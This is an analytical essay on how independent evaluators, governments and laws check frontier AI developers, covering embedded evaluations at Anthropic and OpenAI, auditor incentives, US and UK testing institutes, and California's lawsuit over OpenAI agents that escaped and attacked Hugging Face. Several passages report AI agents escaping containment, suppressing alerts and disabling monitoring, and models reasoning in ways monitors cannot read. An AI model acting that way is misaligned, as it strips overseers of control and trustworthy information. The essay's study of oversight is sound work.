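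| Who decides what it publishes? | METR, subject to defined redactions that it may dispute in public | Apollo and Transluce, subject to redactions whose effect they may explain |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops and office space, but Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

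Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. They also get more information than those in the bottom tier, who do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

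OpenAI's arrangement drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and suspected that the company was retreating from the pledge. Transluce, a non-profit and one of the assessors, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

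OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. The lack of standards may be a good reason to begin with a pilot, but it didn't stop Anthropic from giving METR much wider access within five weeks of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's programme could still grow into what he described. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't finalised the details.

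### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays

A company that chooses its own evaluator can get a flattering result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their average is 3%, but a company that picks the most optimistic one can announce that an independent expert put the risk at 1%. Nobody has lied. (These figures are illustrative.)

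Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have chosen evaluators for their leniency so far. Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR had published awkward findings about both companies before they invited it in. But a tough evaluator knows that the company can pick a more lenient one next year.

METR can evaluate some models without the developer's involvement. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three such evaluations from 2025, of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Outsiders could download those models and test them as they liked. They can't do that with a model that exists only on a developer's own servers, and the most worrying models of 2026 were mostly of that kind.

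Money is less of a problem for METR, which accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Free computing is much less corrupting than a fee, since an evaluator can't use it to pay salaries.

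However, an evaluator funded by donations still depends on the companies for access to the systems it evaluates. METR's donors support it largely because it can examine the most advanced systems, and they would value it much less if no developer let it in. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test, but any embedded evaluator probably can't fully meet the operational part.

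Commercial evaluators have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. A consulting firm normally wants its client to hire it again, which may discourage it from writing a damning report.

Goodfire is the hardest of OpenAI's four assessors to describe as a check. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them, and OpenAI says their findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Because Goodfire helps build OpenAI's models, it is badly placed to judge them, though it may well make them safer and plans to publish some of what it learns.

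OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules matter because the field is small and people often move between developers and evaluators, as METR's founder did when she left OpenAI.

### What an evaluator may see

METR's access at Anthropic excludes only customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design). The first two exclusions seem reasonable, since METR can judge most risks from AI agents without reading a customer's files or a lawyer's advice.

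Excluding model architecture could matter more. Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, and a new design might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. METR could still notice that the reasoning had become less informative, but it might not learn why, or hear in advance that such a design was coming. Still, Anthropic's worry about leaks is understandable, because a rival could quickly copy a successful design.

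OpenAI divided its programme by subject. Apollo has a team of six working inside the company for four months, and will examine four claims:

- training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers
- strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

For the first stage of this work, Apollo gets selected models (some unreleased), saved versions from different points in training, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This is far more than an evaluator normally gets before a release. OpenAI's general description of the programme, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also mentions source code and discussions with researchers. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical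 feasibility or intellectual property.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote.) In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

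Transluce's pilot is smaller. Starting in early December, Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter leads. Transluce also promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

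That promise is useful because readers usually can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing in some part of the company or was never given access to it. With a list of refusals, readers know where to be suspicious, and OpenAI has a little more reason to grant access.

A narrow assessment can still be good, but here OpenAI decides what the assessment covers. If the problem lies in a training run or department that OpenAI left out, even excellent assessors won't find it.

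### Whom an evaluator may talk to

A company's documents usually describe what it meant to do, while its employees know what happened. Employees can also tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared METR to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

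At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

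This rule would discourage the employees Apollo most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning probably won't mention it to an assessor who must first tell the company about the conversation. Approved employees may be candid, but they are aware that OpenAI knows who they are.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is fair in that an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a careless quotation could mislead the public. But it also protects a company whose official answers are wrong, because if an employee contradicted one of them, Apollo would need to find other proof or ask OpenAI to confirm the contradiction.

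Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

METR had proposed a simpler solution the day before Anthropic's announcement, when it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

By then, what employees were allowed to tell evaluators had become a bitter subject at OpenAI. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

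The background was a dispute about models' written reasoning. Over the summer, some people at AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

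On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

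OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had revealed. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

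The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he objects that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the three were "fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

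Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong.

OpenAI hasn't published evidence that any of the three researchers leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI punished them for their views. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a rule about communication and also annoy their managers. The disappearing messages make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence, but Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution.

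Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since announced new work with METR, although its scope is narrower than METR wanted.

The dismissals may have made evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but it is plausible because employees can't easily avoid an offence that the company won't describe. Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes some, and a nervous employee may welcome an approved list. Better rules would also cover what employees who aren't on the list can safely tell an auditor.

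### Redactions and other compromises

METR has been unusually frank about what it gives up in return for companies' cooperation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

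No company had the right to approve the public report itself. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response.

Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked its private report could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. The four named companies all stayed to the end, but a reader can't tell whether others dropped out. An exit clause like this probably makes it easier to recruit nervous companies, but it also means that the companies in the published report could be the ones with the least to hide.

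The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was subjective. It needed fairly strong reasons to challenge a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

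METR says it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but this reliance gave METR a reason to judge unflattering claims weak. METR stands by its conclusions, and we have no evidence that it hid anything important, though we rely mainly on METR's own account for this.

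METR's terms had improved by November, when it published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

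For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories it had announced in October were much narrower, though they may have been part of a separate agreement. A reader who had heard only about the "narrowly defined" redactions would not have expected most of METR's best evidence to be missing.

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on what training encouraged and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is good but will be hard to enforce, because a company's most embarrassing information is often also confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions may do more to restrain OpenAI.

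Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. It can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The public therefore won't see its results on the kind of model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's worst known accident. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is much better than giving them only to the managers whose work it assessed. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public has to trust it to act.

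### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

No experiment has tested whether AI evaluators are lenient with the companies that choose them. The best experimental evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the law required certain plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years. The other half continued as before, so the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the rules.

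Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor's fee came from a central pool at a fixed rate, so a plant couldn't reward a friendly report or punish a harsh one. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants to check whether the auditor had reported truthfully. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

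In a hypothetical example, an auditor earns $10,000 a year from a plant and will lose the plant's business if it reports illegal pollution. If it lies, it has a 5% chance of getting caught and paying a $50,000 penalty. Lying costs it $2,500 on average and honesty costs it $10,000, so it lies. If auditors are instead assigned at random and paid centrally, honesty costs the auditor nothing, so even a 5% chance of getting caught makes lying more expensive than honesty. If re-checks raise that chance to 20%, the average cost of lying rises to $10,000.

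Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than their character.

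The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of the plants under the old rules. The improvement was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, central payment might have achieved little without the re-checks.

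### Which of these features AI evaluation has

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and AI evaluation has no system for assigning evaluators at random. OpenAI also approves individual members of Transluce's team, which it says is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The field is small, and perhaps two or three evaluators could do any particular job well. A lottery among three qualified evaluators would still prevent a company from always picking the most agreeable one. Alternatively, an independent body could choose the evaluator.

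Central payment exists in part, almost by accident. METR's donors play much the same role as Gujarat's central pool, because a developer can't cut METR's budget after a harsh report. But a developer can still decline to invite METR back, as if the plant in the made-up example could lock its gates to an auditor paid from a central pool. Donors may also lose interest, and the arrangement doesn't cover commercial evaluators.

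Evaluators' work is re-checked only occasionally. AISI and CAISI sometimes test the same model, and METR caught a mistake in its own review of Anthropic's staff survey when it looked at the survey again. But nobody routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's work. Developers could allow this with fairly little effort by giving a second team the same access to a few hundred of the transcripts the first team read. This would be especially useful where an evaluator relies on AI agents for its analysis, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators also don't earn more for being accurate, and such a bonus would be hard to set when nobody knows the right answer.

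In AI, these reforms would probably make reports somewhat blunter and perhaps lead to more criticism of companies by name, but we shouldn't expect them to reduce false reports by 80%, as they did in Gujarat. Auditors there were inventing measurements, and nobody has shown that METR, Apollo or Transluce does anything similar. The compromises METR admits to are milder, such as leaving out a claim or not fighting a redaction.

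The auditors in the Gujarat experiment also had two advantages that most AI evaluators lack. They measured pollution against a legal limit, so a re-check could show that a report was false, and the regulator could penalise or close plants when it received honest reports.

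## How much power do governments give to the check?

Few people who test AI models have legal backing comparable to Gujarat's pollution law. The British and American institutes can't require a developer to hand over a model, and several laws that bind developers leave outside testing optional.

### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, do similar work, but AISI has far more support. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the funding difference at a factor of eight, which may be because it covers different years or counts different spending.

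The American centre has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money, partly because good testers can easily earn more in the private sector.

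Brundage and colleagues guessed that continuous, high-assurance auditing of a single developer would cost several million dollars a year. At $3 million each, auditing six developers would cost $18 million a year, nearly twice the centre's budget and almost all the money the bill would provide.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now its acting director.

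In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had already made it take down an announcement about testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing.

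The centre kept testing models throughout. But if its results go only to the government and the developer, customers and investors can't react to them, and the public can't tell whether the tests found nothing worrying or officials kept a worrying result quiet. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve the centre's role, perhaps because it valued the centre's work, or perhaps only because it preferred civilian testers to the security agencies that wanted more control.

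The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, also reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June somewhat supports the second view. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president. The centre's director was reportedly briefed on the model, and his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown, yet their work had little influence. Testers with direct access to the White House might have had a better chance of explaining that weaker models could do the same things.

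Britain's institute, AISI, is also close to its head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulators' work. The American arrangement is therefore probably worrying for reasons other than closeness to political leaders. AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders can see when ministers or companies ignore them. CAISSI is now close to political leaders but doesn't publish its results, and an informal reporting line may leave no record of what the testers advised.

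Transformer also noticed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American centre. This is a rough measure, because a company can leave out findings that government testers gave it in confidence, but it fits the difference in staff and money between the two bodies.

### When Washington asked companies to bypass Britain

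AISI's larger budget didn't protect its access to new models. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions.

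It isn't clear how far the companies complied. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the request either came later or didn't stop all the testing.

Even so, the episode shows a weakness in voluntary access. AISI needs a developer's consent, and a developer that depends on its own government's goodwill may withdraw that consent when the government asks, without anyone breaking a contract or going to court. AISI could still test the model after release, like anyone else, but it would lose the chance to have faults fixed before customers were exposed to them. American users would also be worse off, since they benefit from the fixes.

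A British law requiring access would help only partly. Britain could ban a company from selling an untested model to British customers, but forcing a company in California to send over an unreleased model against the US government's wishes would be much harder.

### A government test that the public can't see

The executive order that halted the centre's reports, EO 14409, created a separate testing system. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and that officials finished the testing framework by their August deadline. The tests cover hacking ability, and companies can decline to take part. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

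The order itself is public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified test of advanced hacking skills, and a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get early access.

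Thirty days is generous compared with the three working days AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6. There are also good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to do well on a published one and criminals could learn from it. But the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake.

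Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. She also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies currently can't know whether they qualify.

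Her assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because she wants the Defense Department to appoint them and the NSA is part of that department. The assessors could probably still catch technical errors, which are her main concern, but they would be less useful if the NSA had political reasons to call a model safe or dangerous.

Secrecy also narrows what the government looks for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, according to América TeVé. For example, a classified test of a model's hacking ability won't show whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

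In May, before Trump signed the order, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Over the following weeks, the US government partly answered that objection by showing with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that it can impose consequences. But a company can't easily predict when it will do so, and a developer in favour with the president might escape consequences that a rival would face for the same fault. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, was among those who warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

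### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document from 29 September 2026, calls for more than a hacking test. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

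Under the Accord, each company promises to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives the reports. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law.

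On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

An auditor hired on the last permitted day would therefore have one month to examine a frontier developer before the committee meets. The committee might also meet on the day the minimum standards take effect. As a result, the first reviews will probably cover what companies plan to do, with little evidence on whether the controls work, and shouldn't be treated as audits. They should still go ahead on schedule, because a board that has to ask about controls in January may get them built sooner.

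OpenAI linked its November assessments to the Accord, as ITPro reported, but it had promised embedded evaluators before the Accord existed.

CNA's account of the December agreement includes no penalty for missing a date and no duty to publish what the auditor finds. The company also chooses its own auditor. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asked what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own, according to América TeVé. Government testers could usefully re-check some of the private auditors' work, but the administration hasn't said how it will supervise the companies.

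The president's AI task force took a firmer line on 9 October, when it said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such reports would at least give the government something to compare with an auditor's account.

### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have gone further and passed binding laws. The table gives their main terms. The European and Californian thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

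| Law | Who it covers | Outside review | Starts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The Act requires evaluations but not by outsiders; its code of practice normally requires outside evaluators | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
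| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No compulsory audit | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

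The European law gives the check the most power. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither of the two American state laws gives any outsider comparable legal power.

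The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception makes sense in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organisations, but a company that doesn't want to be evaluated could search half-heartedly. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

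SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. The requirement to follow the framework gives voluntary safety policies some legal force. The company can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

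The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can address the problem. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR would need protection from another law or a contract, which matters given the dismissals at OpenAI.

In the earlier example, an extra week of testing cost the developer $40 million and was worth only $10 million to it. If outsiders catch three faults in four, and each one caught leads to a $1 million fine, the value of the week rises to $10,015,000. That is still far below the cost, so fines of this size wouldn't change the developer's decision.

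If the developer has $50 billion in annual turnover and faces the largest European fine, $1.5 billion, the week becomes worth $32.5 million. This is a real incentive, but still less than the $40 million cost. The calculation overstates the incentive, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and can fine a company only for breaching a duty, not for every fault in a model. An order to withdraw the model could cost a company much more.

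A small fine can still be useful if it makes developers disclose information. A developer that has to report an incident may lose customers or face a lawsuit, and either could cost it far more than $1 million. The American laws seem to depend largely on this indirect effect. The revenue threshold in SB 53 spares small developers the law's heaviest duties, which partly answers critics who argue that safety rules favour large firms.

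Some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Developers could not refuse an audit under such a law, but it would still have to specify who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first state lawsuit over the hacking incidents of 2026 will test whether findings about a developer can have legal consequences. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

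The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which lawmakers wrote with AI in mind. California alleges under the unfair competition law that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and under the nuisance law that the company's conduct endangers the public.

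The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI supports part of this in its August report, where it accepts that some warnings could have led to an earlier response. But a company can miss a warning without breaking the law, and no court has yet ruled on these allegations.

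California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). OpenAI says it hasn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both statements can be true. If the escapes were minor, they would show that containment often fails, but not that OpenAI risked a disaster each time.

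California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. In its complaint, the state alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

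The last point is partly fair, because Anthropic's models broke into real systems too. But the Hugging Face attack was much larger, and a state doesn't have to sue every company at once. A ruling against OpenAI would also be a warning to its rivals.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and add other safeguards. He said the state could also use discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence, to get a fuller account of what happened. METR couldn't investigate why OpenAI let the June test continue, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over the relevant messages and its staff to testify.

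One small question discovery might settle is how OpenAI realised it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realised this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI credits a new internal alert on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring worked, though late, if the alert came first, but it was worse than the report suggests if Hugging Face had to tell the company.

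Myrow points out that a settlement before trial could keep much of this evidence from the public. A settlement could still require OpenAI to change how it tests models, and perhaps to accept an outside monitor.

California wants penalties and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum could be $2.5 billion if the court counts a million misled users, or $25,000 if it counts ten misleading statements.

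The suit may also make developers less open. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers might respond by writing less down or giving outside evaluators narrower questions. A law that requires incident reports and punishes concealment would reduce this problem, because developers would also face a risk if they stayed silent. A court could also reduce the penalty for a developer that disclosed promptly and completely.

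California has an awkward financial interest in the AI industry. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, which is a mildly encouraging sign that governments may confront companies they depend on.

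California sued within four months of the attack, which is fast for a government, but in that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1. Other authorities could follow. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, though its investigations can take years.

### Who would check the auditors?

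The Accord will create several new auditing contracts by the end of 2026, and no official body accredits the firms that could take them. The accreditation that Brundage and colleagues want has a precedent in financial auditing. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them.

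California lawmakers proposed two approaches in 2025. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about the auditors. The original version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm.

The main objection to private auditing is that auditors may compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. Legal protection like that in SB 813 could make this worse, because a company would have a stronger reason to choose a lenient auditor.

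An accreditor can change an auditor's incentives. Suppose an auditor has ten clients that pay the same fee, and one will leave unless it gets a favourable report. An honest auditor would lose that client, while one that gives in would keep all ten unless the accreditor finds out and revokes its licence. Counting only one year's fees, giving in stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes 10%.

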